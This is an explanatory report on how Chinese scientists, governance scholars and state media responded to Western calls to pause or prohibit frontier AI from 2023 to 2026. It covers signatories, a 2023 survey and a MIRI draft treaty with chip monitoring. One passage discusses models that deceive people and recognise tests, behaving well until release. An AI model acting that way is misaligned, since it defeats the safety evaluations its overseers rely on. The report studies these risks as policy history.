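# How Chinese Scholars Have Responded to Western Calls to Pause or Halt Frontier AI

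## Which calls to pause or halt AI did Chinese scholars answer, and who are they?

Since March 2023, Western scientists, campaigners and AI company employees have repeatedly called on developers or governments to stop, ban or slow work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Chinese scientists and scholars have answered several of these calls. Some signed them, while others objected that a stop would preserve the United States' lead, wanted tighter rules without a slowdown, or named conditions under which they would accept a joint limit. Their answers bear on whether any such stop could work, because American and Chinese companies build most frontier systems, and if only one country stopped, the other could continue.

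The proposals call for different measures. A pause stops the training of systems above some level of capability for a stated time. A pause imposed by governments is a moratorium, whatever its length. A prohibition bans building a kind of system until stated conditions hold. A slowdown reduces the speed of progress without stopping it, and its American advocates in 2026 call it "pacing". A verifiable halt is a stop that each party can check the others are keeping. A scholar can consistently support a prohibition on one kind of system and oppose a slowdown of everything else, so it matters which text a remark was about.

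### What the proposals ask for

The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter did not call for a halt to AI development in general. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit, while developers worked on making existing systems safer and more accurate.

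Fortune (2023) pointed out that FLI had not explained how anyone would verify the pause. FLI also did not say how to measure "more powerful" or name any country, though "all AI labs" presumably included Chinese ones.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its second and much more demanding text, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. Superintelligence here means AI that can greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

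The narrow target probably made the statement easier to sign. Nobody has built superintelligence, so signatories give up no existing product and can still support training large models for ordinary uses. The same narrowness makes the ban hard to enforce. FLI did not say who would judge whether scientists had reached consensus, how much public support was needed, or when improving a general-purpose model becomes "developing" superintelligence.

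*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what a checkable ban would involve. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Their report contains a full draft treaty led by the United States and China. They chose two leaders because they estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

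The draft treaty's main limit is on FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members could not train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had already released, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training a new model on that scale would break the treaty.

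States would enforce the count through the chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of factories. Intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to move them into monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve each run in the monitored band. Any member could request an inspection at short notice, and an Executive Council, at first just the two governments, would decide unanimously.

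Counting operations is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single chip within three years to catch the same models. They would therefore also restrict research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, and check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. This is the most intrusive part of the plan and the hardest to do without, since a limit on hardware alone would become less effective over time.

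The halt would last until AI development no longer threatened catastrophe, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They list possible conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A member could leave on 12 months' notice. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, at the extreme, launch military strikes. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that neither government, as of mid-2025, was worried enough about the danger to agree to it.

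The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for far less. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. The employees add that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

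As Mowshowitz stressed, the signatories asked for the option to be prepared and did not yet ask anyone to slow down. That wording led OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse the letter. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. The signatories proposed no limit and did not mention China, so a reader in Beijing had little to accept or refuse.

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more definite proposal in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he urged companies to slow the rate at which their models improve, without "halting model training or technical progress" and without giving up the US lead. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Chinese scholars who objected to a slowdown in the last months of 2026 were therefore mostly responding to Amodei, who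 opposes a pause himself.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who must comply | How others check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories, with a government moratorium as fallback | "Public and verifiable", with no method | Time; no formal test for restarting |
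| Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No set length | Everyone, by implication | No method | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | Member states, led by the US and China, with pressure on the rest | Chip tracking, monitored facilities, inspectors, national intelligence | A proven record in alignment, controls on misuse and other conditions still open to negotiation |
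| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Nobody; the request goes to the US government | Signatories want the tools for this built | Not applicable |
| Essay by Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing; capabilities would grow more slowly | He hopes to gain a year or two | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then other countries | Outside evaluators working inside each company | No end point among his three steps |

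### Who answered from China

The AI scientists are the group with the most technical authority, and they disagree with one another. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has worked for years on AI ethics and safety. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. According to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao told a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 that "development is paramount". His committee seat makes him less independent than a professor with no official role, but his views may better reflect what officials hear.

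Governance scholars study how states should regulate AI. Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), moderated the panel on which Gao spoke. Gong Ke, who also spoke on the panel, is executive director of the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies. These scholars tend to discuss instruments such as incident reports, standards and audits, so they often answer a call for a pause with a counter-proposal. This makes a simple count of supporters and opponents misleading.

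Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, both of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), are international relations scholars who study the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. For them, the first questions about a limit on AI are whom it would favour and whether either side would trust the other to keep it. Yao, Xue, Xiao and Sun all work at Tsinghua, so several opinions that Western readers encounter separately come from one university. A survey of Chinese academia at large could well produce different results.

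Finally, trade and industry analysts appear mostly in the state press. In mid-September 2026, days after Amodei's essay, the state-run *Global Times* ran two English-language articles on the American debate. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, relayed a warning from "Chinese experts" against treating AI as a contest with one winner. Two days later, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cited "Chinese experts" as saying that both American camps want to contain China. Such collective attributions don't show how many people hold a view or how well they know the field, so they are better evidence of the newspaper's line than of scholarly opinion.

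### How to read their public statements

Chinese scholars speak within limits that outsiders can only partly see. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three leading researchers, says that experts generally avoid stating beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and that a prominent one may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. According to the essay, experts have considerable leeway where the leadership has not yet settled on a view, and what they choose to say then is some indication of what they think. If that is right, an opinion given before officials took a public line is stronger evidence of what the person thinks than the same opinion given afterwards.

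Scholars' views can also change. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed FLI's letter in 2023. According to Logogram, he argued in an interview two years later for building stronger defences instead of slowing capabilities, but did not disown his signature.

Logogram doubts that Chinese talk of AI safety is a performance for foreigners, as some Western readers suspect, because most of the statements in the essay come from Chinese-language platforms, and many are speeches to wholly Chinese audiences. The author acknowledges that some experts may speak up mainly to join an international class of far-sighted technologists. The *Global Times* articles, however, were in English and criticised American policy, and the same analysts might put things differently in a Chinese seminar. A view that a scholar repeats in both Chinese and English deserves more weight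 than one that exists only in English.

Accounts of the Hong Kong forum also differ in whom the journalists chose to quote. The Free Press Journal, an Indian outlet drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, focused on Gao, Xue and Gong and the rejection of a slowdown. Xie (谢, 2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts and scholars gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"), quoted university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on trustworthy AI and the city's role as a bridge. The article does not mention Amodei, a slowdown or recursive self-improvement, though the reporter may have filed before the panel took place. Its readers would not learn that senior Chinese scientists had debated the American proposals. The Free Press Journal does report that debate, but its few secondhand quotations are not enough to show the mood of the whole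 event.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Nobody would expect a scholar in China to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of frontier AI companies addressed to the US government. FLI's petitions were open to anyone, but the institute's page for the 2023 letter lists translations into French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, and none into Chinese. A Chinese researcher who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, never read it, or thought it unwise for someone at a state institution to sign a foreign petition. When a scholar who used to talk about the danger stops after the state press has taken a side, the reason could as easily be caution as a change of mind.

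## How did Chinese academics respond to the 2023 pause letter?

A few academics in mainland China and Hong Kong signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in spring 2023, and those who explained why often had reservations about it. Two state-run newspapers, writing in English, supported a pause. Respondents to an online survey from the same weeks split almost evenly over stopping, but almost all favored mandatory rules. None of these people is on record as arguing that spring that a pause would preserve the US lead, an argument that later became common in China.

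### Who signed, and with what reservations

The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, from early April 2023, gives the fullest account of the early signatories. The most alarmed of them was Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. He said other people had expected AI to take decades or centuries to grow beyond human imagination, but "we only have a couple of years". ChatGPT had learned entirely from human language, and Cai saw no reason to assume that a stronger system would inherit only people's good side. He wanted people to spend the remaining years living alongside AI in the metaverse and teaching it good behaviour, a remedy quite different from the audited safety protocols FLI wanted.

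Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, told the newspaper that he did not agree with everything in the letter but had signed because he shared its security concerns and hoped for "a better system to coordinate LLM development activities across big companies" (LLMs are large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT). He also expected GPT-4 and larger models to raise productivity and put many people out of work. Companies could coordinate without pausing training, so Zhang's signature is weak evidence that he supported the six-month pause.

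Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, talked mainly about teaching. His university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while staff agreed on a policy for homework and assessment. "We're not banning this forever," he said. Like the six-month pause FLI proposed, the university's measure was meant to give an institution time to prepare, but it restricted the use of an existing product rather than the training of new ones.

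The newspaper also quoted Zhao Yaxiong and Chen Yongli, who run start-ups, so their signatures count as industry opinion. Zhao and Zhang both wanted more scrutiny of AI, according to *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, Communications Today's fuller reprint of the article. Zhao gave the example of people who had begun asking ChatGPT to grade research papers about chatbots, which he thought had already let AI start judging human work.

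How many other academics signed is hard to establish. A blog's unofficial copy of an early list, Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), runs to 1,341 entries. At least six of them give a university or research institute in mainland China or Hong Kong:

- Cai, Zhang and Ngan
- Hao Liu of Zhejiang Lab
- Xiaoxuan Jia of Tsinghua University
- Ilya Vinnikov, who heads a molecular neurobiology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University

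Xiaohu Zhu, founder of the Center for Safe AGI, is also on the list. The copy has flaws, such as listing several people twice, and FLI's own page gives an address for anyone whose signature was added in error. But the copy is probably reasonably accurate, because it includes all five signatories quoted by the *South China Morning Post*, with matching employers.

Six names in 1,341 is a very small share for a country with so many AI researchers. The lack of a Chinese translation must account for some of this. The six also don't represent China's AI scientists, since Ngan holds a chair in materials science and Vinnikov is a neurobiologist. Their signatures are better evidence of worry among educated people outside the field than among its leaders.

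### Zeng Yi's signature and his reasons

Zeng Yi was a more consequential signatory because he works on AI ethics and sat on UNESCO's expert group on the subject. Neither his name nor Huang Tiejun's is in the early list. The source for Huang's signature is the Logogram essay.

There is better evidence that Zeng signed. On 12 May 2023 the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* printed Shen's (2023) interview with him, *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi"), under a headline about why he signed in support of a pause. Shen asked him this directly, and Zeng answered without disputing that he had signed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo updated in October 2026, also lists him as a signatory and cites FLI's page. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is open to cooperation, so the interview is the stronger source. Zeng presumably signed after somebody copied the early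 list, though the copyist may have omitted his name.

Zeng told Shen that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become an actual one within weeks. He said every AI company was building large models, but few of them talked about how to prevent harm. He thought a six-month pause was necessary because people had started experimenting "too early and too aggressively" before they were ready. He described six months as a proposal worth trying and much better than no preparation, but he doubted that anyone could think through the risks and guard against them in that time. Several Western critics, by contrast, called the letter too drastic.

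His reasons did not depend on AI soon becoming smarter than people. In the same interview he described existing systems as information-processing tools that look intelligent but have no real understanding. He worried that easily fabricated information makes people unable to trust what they see and hear, and that organisations hand decisions to a tool that cannot bear responsibility for them. He thought the challenge of AI might be more urgent than climate change. He wanted ethical principles, legislation, and technical work to build legal requirements into the systems, with regulators and engineers adjusting to each other. A pause would allow time for this work, and he did not present it as a substitute.

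On 11 April, a month before the interview, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules that regulated generative AI without pausing it. Zeng therefore defended the pause in a Chinese-language official newspaper after the government had chosen a different approach, which makes it more likely that he was giving his own opinion.

### The newspapers and the policy scholars

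*Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), an unsigned China Daily comment from 3 April, went further than most of the academic signatories. "It is time that a suspension button is pressed for giant AI systems," the newspaper wrote, calling this the only way to stop such systems from becoming uncontrollable. A photo caption noted that leading Chinese technology companies had said days earlier that they did not want a pause or a slowdown, so the state newspaper was siding with the letter against the country's own industry.

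Ten days later, *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (Gong, 2023), published in another state-run newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, was a little less supportive. Gong reported the objection that FLI focused too much on hypothetical, long-term risks, and judged that the letter "isn't perfect" but was right in spirit. OpenAI had said that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems and should agree to limit the growth of computing power. Gong agreed with FLI that this point had arrived. Gong ended by calling for more laws and regulation "before it's too late", but didn't say whether Chinese laboratories should stop.

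Neither article quotes a Chinese scholar. Gong cites the American professor Gary Marcus and Simeon Campos, who runs a European safety start-up, while *China Daily* relies on the 2017 Asilomar principles, guidelines that also came out of the FLI circle. Both pieces were in English and neither was a news report or a policy document, so they show what editors were willing to print for foreign readers but little about official policy. Both are far less suspicious in tone than the *Global Times* articles of September 2026. The proposal may have been easier to welcome in spring 2023 because no Chinese company had released a model as strong as GPT-4, so a ban on training anything stronger would have stopped American laboratories first.

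Tsinghua's main institute for AI governance, the Institute for AI International Governance, also gave the pause some publicity. In May 2023 it published *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023), a short notice featuring the Berkeley professor, who was one of the letter's first signatories and sits on the institute's academic committee. Russell recalls asking Microsoft whether its system had goals of its own and being told that the company had no idea. Promoting an adviser's remark doesn't necessarily mean the institute adopted his position, but it was evidently willing to put "must be paused" in a headline.

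Liang Zheng, the institute's deputy dean, took a calmer view when Shen interviewed him for the main article on the same newspaper page. He began with the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot predict a technology's effects before it exists, and once it is in wide use, it is too late or too expensive to change. Liang thought people had repeatedly escaped the dilemma by adapting as they went. Manufacturers fitted brakes before cars reached the mass market, and engineers were still adding safety devices such as airbags a century later. He conceded that this time the technology was moving "too fast", but thought governments had responded reasonably quickly. Britain had published a white paper in March, Italy had blocked ChatGPT at the end of that month, and China had issued its draft rules less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

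Liang said the Chinese draft put a "halter" on generative AI by requiring developers to use reliable data, tell users when AI had produced the content, and accept liability for harm. He wanted regulators to add tiers, with strict control or great caution in high-risk fields and little more than a label on AI output in offices and entertainment. He didn't explicitly reject the six-month pause, but if AI can be regulated while it develops, there is not much reason to pause it. Other Tsinghua governance scholars made similar arguments in later years.

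The weakness of the car analogy is that drivers and engineers learned from accidents that were each limited in scale. Zeng and Cai feared that AI might not allow that kind of learning, and Liang partly conceded this when he said how fast the technology was moving. But he compared intelligence to a solid ball and put large models at its outermost layer, still far from the core, so he saw little chance that they would escape control soon. Zeng had an equally low opinion of the models' understanding but still wanted a pause. In May 2023 the two men disagreed mainly about how well regulators could keep up.

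Nobody in these articles speaks as a specialist in international relations. This may only reflect whom the journalists called. Reporters and their sources also did not discuss the letter that spring in terms of strategic rivalry with the United States, and the scholars who now study that rivalry had little occasion to comment.

### The survey of 566 people

Within days of the letter, Zeng's centres had tried to measure opinion more widely. They published the results in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*, by Zeng, Sun Kang, Lu Enmeng and Zhao Feifei. The anonymous online questionnaire had drawn 566 people from most of China's provinces by 4 April 2023. Respondents chose among several answers to FLI's proposal. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and each comes out very close to a whole number.

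| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Supports a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% | 32 |
| Does not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Does not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not accounted for | 6.88% | 39 |

Together, the first two rows show 187 people in favour of some pause, while 173 were opposed. Even in a random sample of this size, a gap of 14 could easily be chance. The 167 who expected no effect are hard to assign to a side, because a person can like the idea of a pause and still think it would not work. Reporting that two thirds of the respondents rejected the letter would therefore be as misleading as reporting that supporters outnumbered opponents.

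Respondents agreed far more about regulation than about a pause. In total, 514 (90.81%) said an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large AI model used in "social services", including 143 of the 173 who opposed a pause. Most also expected continued work on large models to be beneficial, with 476 expecting it to be good for them personally and 487 expecting it to be good for society. Only 79 did not expect a benefit to society, so at least 108 of the 187 people who supported a pause did so despite expecting one.

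Opinion differed by field. Large-model practitioners were the most resistant, with 45.71% against a pause. Still, more than 24% of them and of other AI researchers supported FLI's proposal, and more than 27% of each group supported either that proposal or a wider pause on all large models. Respondents in psychology and cognitive science, health and biology, and the humanities and social sciences were more favourable to a pause than those in AI and computer science. Mandatory frameworks had the support of 81.43% of large-model practitioners, 93.22% of other AI and machine-learning researchers, and 100% of respondents in psychology and cognitive science. This last group was also the most likely to expect harm to society, at 23.52%.

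Supporters of a pause mostly worried about control. They wrote that nobody could see inside or explain models such as GPT-4, that criminals might misuse them, that jobs would disappear, and that governments had no effective way to regulate a technology developing this fast. Some also worried about conscious machines and the enslavement or destruction of humanity. Others admitted that they simply feared the unknown.

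The opponents and doubters gave more practical answers. Many thought that large models did more good than harm, or that China should develop and govern them at the same time. Some said a real stop was impossible and that "calling for a pause is just a show". Others thought the models were overrated and the alarm therefore pointless, and a few of them wanted the state to stop favouring large models in its investment. The summary of these answers does not include the objection that a pause would keep the United States ahead. One recorded comment on rivalry between countries came from a supporter of a pause, who thought large models were dangerous as a tool of that competition.

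### How much weight the survey can bear

The survey is often the only source of figures on Chinese opinion of the letter, but its sample limits what it can show. Respondents chose to take part, and the report does not describe how they were recruited. People who answer a questionnaire about giant AI models in the week of a famous petition are unlikely to resemble the rest of the country, and 92.05% of these respondents had already heard of such models. The survey was not limited to academics either. The report thanks scholars, industry practitioners and the public, and gives no separate result for scholars. Zeng had a stake in the question because he had signed the letter, and people who follow his work may have been more likely to see the survey link.

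The survey's 45.71% figure is published in two versions, and only the second fits the other numbers. The first is that 45.71% of the *opponents* of a pause worked on large models. The second is that 45.71% of the *people who work on large models* opposed a pause. A group of 70 practitioners would produce the second figure if 32 of them opposed a pause, and would also produce the published 81.43% if 57 of them supported mandatory frameworks. The group could also be a multiple of 70. The first version cannot be right, because no whole number of the 173 opponents gives 45.71%. Anyone quoting the survey should use the second.

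If the group was 70, 46% of large-model practitioners opposed a pause, compared with about 28% of everyone else, a gap too wide to be chance in a random sample. Greater opposition is also to be expected from people whose work a pause would interrupt. Some other fields were probably far smaller. The psychologists' 23.52% corresponds to 4 people in 17, and the highest share in any field who expected personal harm, 15.38% in health and biology, corresponds to 2 in 13. Unanimity among 17 psychologists, if that is how many there were, is very weak evidence about psychologists in China.

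The paper also wrongly attributes the comment about rivalry between nations to 0.15% of participants. One person in 566 is 0.18%, so 0.15% would be less than one respondent. The figure may be a share of written comments instead of people, since one comment in roughly 670 would give 0.15%. The error changes nothing important, but nobody should cite the number as a measure of how few Chinese respondents cared about competition.

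The wording of the regulation question also inflated support. Respondents approved of frameworks without being told what they would contain, who would enforce them or what they would cost, and a large majority in most countries would probably do the same. The English phrase "social services" could mean welfare programmes or any service to the public, so it is unclear how many models respondents had in mind. I would trust the survey to show only that, in the letter's first week, informed Chinese respondents disagreed about a pause, a noticeable minority of AI researchers supported one, and many opponents still wanted binding rules. It cannot show what share of Chinese academics agreed with the letter.

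### A second statement in May

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a shorter statement that was easier to sign. It called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a priority, but didn't ask anyone to stop anything. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted more than 370 signatories at the time. The three from China were Zeng, Tsinghua dean Zhang Ya-Qin and Tsinghua assistant professor Zhan Xianyuan, all of whom are on the list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

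Neither Tsinghua scientist appears in the early list of signatories to the pause letter, so Zeng is the only one of the three known to have signed both. Senior scientists at state universities seem to have found it less awkward to agree that AI might end humanity than to ask laboratories to stop work. In July 2023, Zeng told the UN Security Council, in a briefing quoted by MIRI, that nobody had yet given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades.

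## Why did some Chinese scientists sign the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence?

Two senior computer scientists at Tsinghua, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Neither is known to have signed the pause letter two years earlier, and neither seems to have publicly explained why he signed the statement, so the best evidence of their motives is what they had already said and signed about extreme risks from AI. Signing also required them to give up very little, because FLI wanted to ban something nobody had built.

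### Which Chinese scholars signed

The Future of Life Institute listed Yao as a signatory in its newsletter. The evidence for Zhang Ya-Qin comes from the press. *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, an article in South Korea's Asia Business Daily based on reports by CNBC and other outlets, lists both men as signatories at the launch. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the Chinese search company Baidu before he moved to Tsinghua to direct its Institute for AI Industry Research.

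Another prominent signatory, Zhang Peng, is the chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large models, rather than a scholar. He is the only chief executive who signed among the eight AI companies checked in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). FLI found a few current staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories, and nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. It mentioned researchers from Meta in its newsletter but found none in the company check, perhaps because they had left.

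It is unclear whether Zeng Yi, who signed in 2023, signed again in 2025. Neither the Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter nor the Asia Business Daily article names him as a signatory. MIRI credits him with the two 2023 texts and not with this one, but its memo also leaves out Yao's signature, which FLI itself announced, so the omission means little. None of these accounts names Xue Lan, any Hong Kong academic, or any specialist in international relations. But journalists and campaigners pick out famous people, and less famous Chinese academics may well be among the 71,390 signatures FLI later counted, 5,000 of which came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

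Xue shares much of the scientists' concern. In May 2024 he, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, with other researchers, published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*. The article warned that companies were moving towards general systems that act and pursue goals by themselves, which could greatly increase social harm and malicious use. Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management published a Chinese translation in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) ("Professor Xue Lan joins 25 scholars in a major *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks").

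| Scholar | Field | 2025 statement | Earlier joint texts on extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer science | Signed | 2024 *Science* article |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Computer science, with a career in industry | Signed, according to the press | 2023 extinction statement; 2024 *Science* article |
| Zeng Yi | AI research, ethics and governance | Not named as a signatory | 2023 pause letter; 2023 extinction statement |
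| Xue Lan | Public policy | Not named as a signatory | 2024 *Science* article |

Four people are too few to show that computer scientists tended to sign and policy scholars tended not to, and Zeng belongs to both groups. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), he works on brain-inspired AI, philosophy and governance, and sits on China's national committee for governing new-generation AI.

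Personal ties probably mattered too. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* credits Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell with starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. All four signed the 2025 statement. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had spent two years discussing these dangers with two of FLI's most prominent supporters. They also sat with Russell on the academic committee of Xue's institute, so Xue had probably heard of the text, whether or not he signed it.

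Their concern also predated the campaign. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Yao, Zeng and Xue all hold leadership positions in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Yao signed a foreign petition while holding a prominent position at home, and presumably didn't expect it to cause him serious trouble.

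### What the scientists have said about superintelligence

FLI's press release for the launch, by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, contains remarks from more than a dozen supporters, including Bengio, Russell, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry. None of them is Chinese. (FLI's website dates the release March 2026, but the text is from the October launch.)

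Yao's closest published statement dates from June 2025, four months before the call. MIRI quotes a *South China Morning Post* report in which he predicted that large models would start deceiving people when they were intelligent enough, and urged more attention to the "existential risks" of AI.

Deception is a good reason to prefer a conditional ban to a short pause. Developers judge whether a model is safe largely by testing how it behaves. A deceptive model that could recognise a test might behave well until its release, so good results would be very weak evidence of safety, and six more months of the same tests would not help much. FLI's 2025 statement would keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that the system can be built safely and controllably, which puts the burden of proof on the builders. Yao has not made this argument about the statement, and it is only the most natural way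 to link his warning to his signature.

Neither FLI nor the press quotes Zhang Ya-Qin on why he signed. In 2023 he agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, but many people agree with that and still oppose a ban, so his earlier position isn't enough to explain his signature.

Zeng has given the fullest Chinese explanation of the case for such a ban, although it is unclear whether he signed. Peng Fei, a commentator at the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, interviewed him after the statement had attracted support from scientists, and China Daily published English excerpts as *Superintelligence development* in February 2026. Zeng defined superintelligence as intelligence that exceeds people's in every respect, and likened it to a living entity with its own consciousness. In his view, it would be harder to control because people would often fail to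 understand its thoughts and actions. Many hope it will be "super-altruistic", he said, but it might turn out "super-malevolent". He added that because it would be so capable, even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic.

Zeng also argued that present methods would not be enough. Developers can deal with familiar problems, such as privacy leaks and disinformation, by attacking a model, repairing it and evaluating it again. To give models human values, they mostly rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Zeng expected this to fail with superintelligence. He did not say why, but the usual explanation is that people cannot reliably rate answers they do not understand.

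Zeng's long-term solution is hard to reconcile with FLI's wording, which asks for both safety and controllability. He hoped that superintelligence would develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism instead of merely following rules that people impose. Such an AI might be safe, but it would not obviously be controllable, because it could refuse an instruction it thought wrong. It is also unclear how scientists would check that its altruism was real, especially if Yao is right about deception.

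Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In a March 2024 interview, he said of a superintelligence that "it will see humans as humans see ants", and added that many people expect it to compete with humanity for resources. His worry about resources does not require a malicious machine, just as people who destroy ants' nests usually do so because they want the ground, not because they hate ants.

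The reasons he gave Shen in 2023 were quite different, mainly concerning fabricated information and the careless use of existing systems. With superintelligence, he had a much stronger but less immediate case for caution.

Even so, the *China Daily* excerpts do not endorse a prohibition. Zeng said it was "better to slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety", and that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent the "reckless development of superintelligence in the absence of rules". That leaves room for careful development under rules. So does a report he co-led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference in November 2025, a month after FLI launched its call. According to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the safety organisation Concordia AI, the report's roughly 40 contributors proposed emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments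 and halting the use of models once somebody has identified a catastrophic risk. FLI, by contrast, wants developers to stop before anyone has identified such a risk.

### Why this text was easier to sign than the 2023 letter

A Chinese scientist could sign the 2025 text without criticising a Chinese company or asking a colleague to cancel a training run. It sets no benchmark or minimum length for a halt, and FLI introduces it by referring only to "many leading AI companies" that are trying to build superintelligence. The 2023 letter named GPT-4 as its benchmark and asked for a pause of at least six months, so any laboratory could work out what it would have to stop doing.

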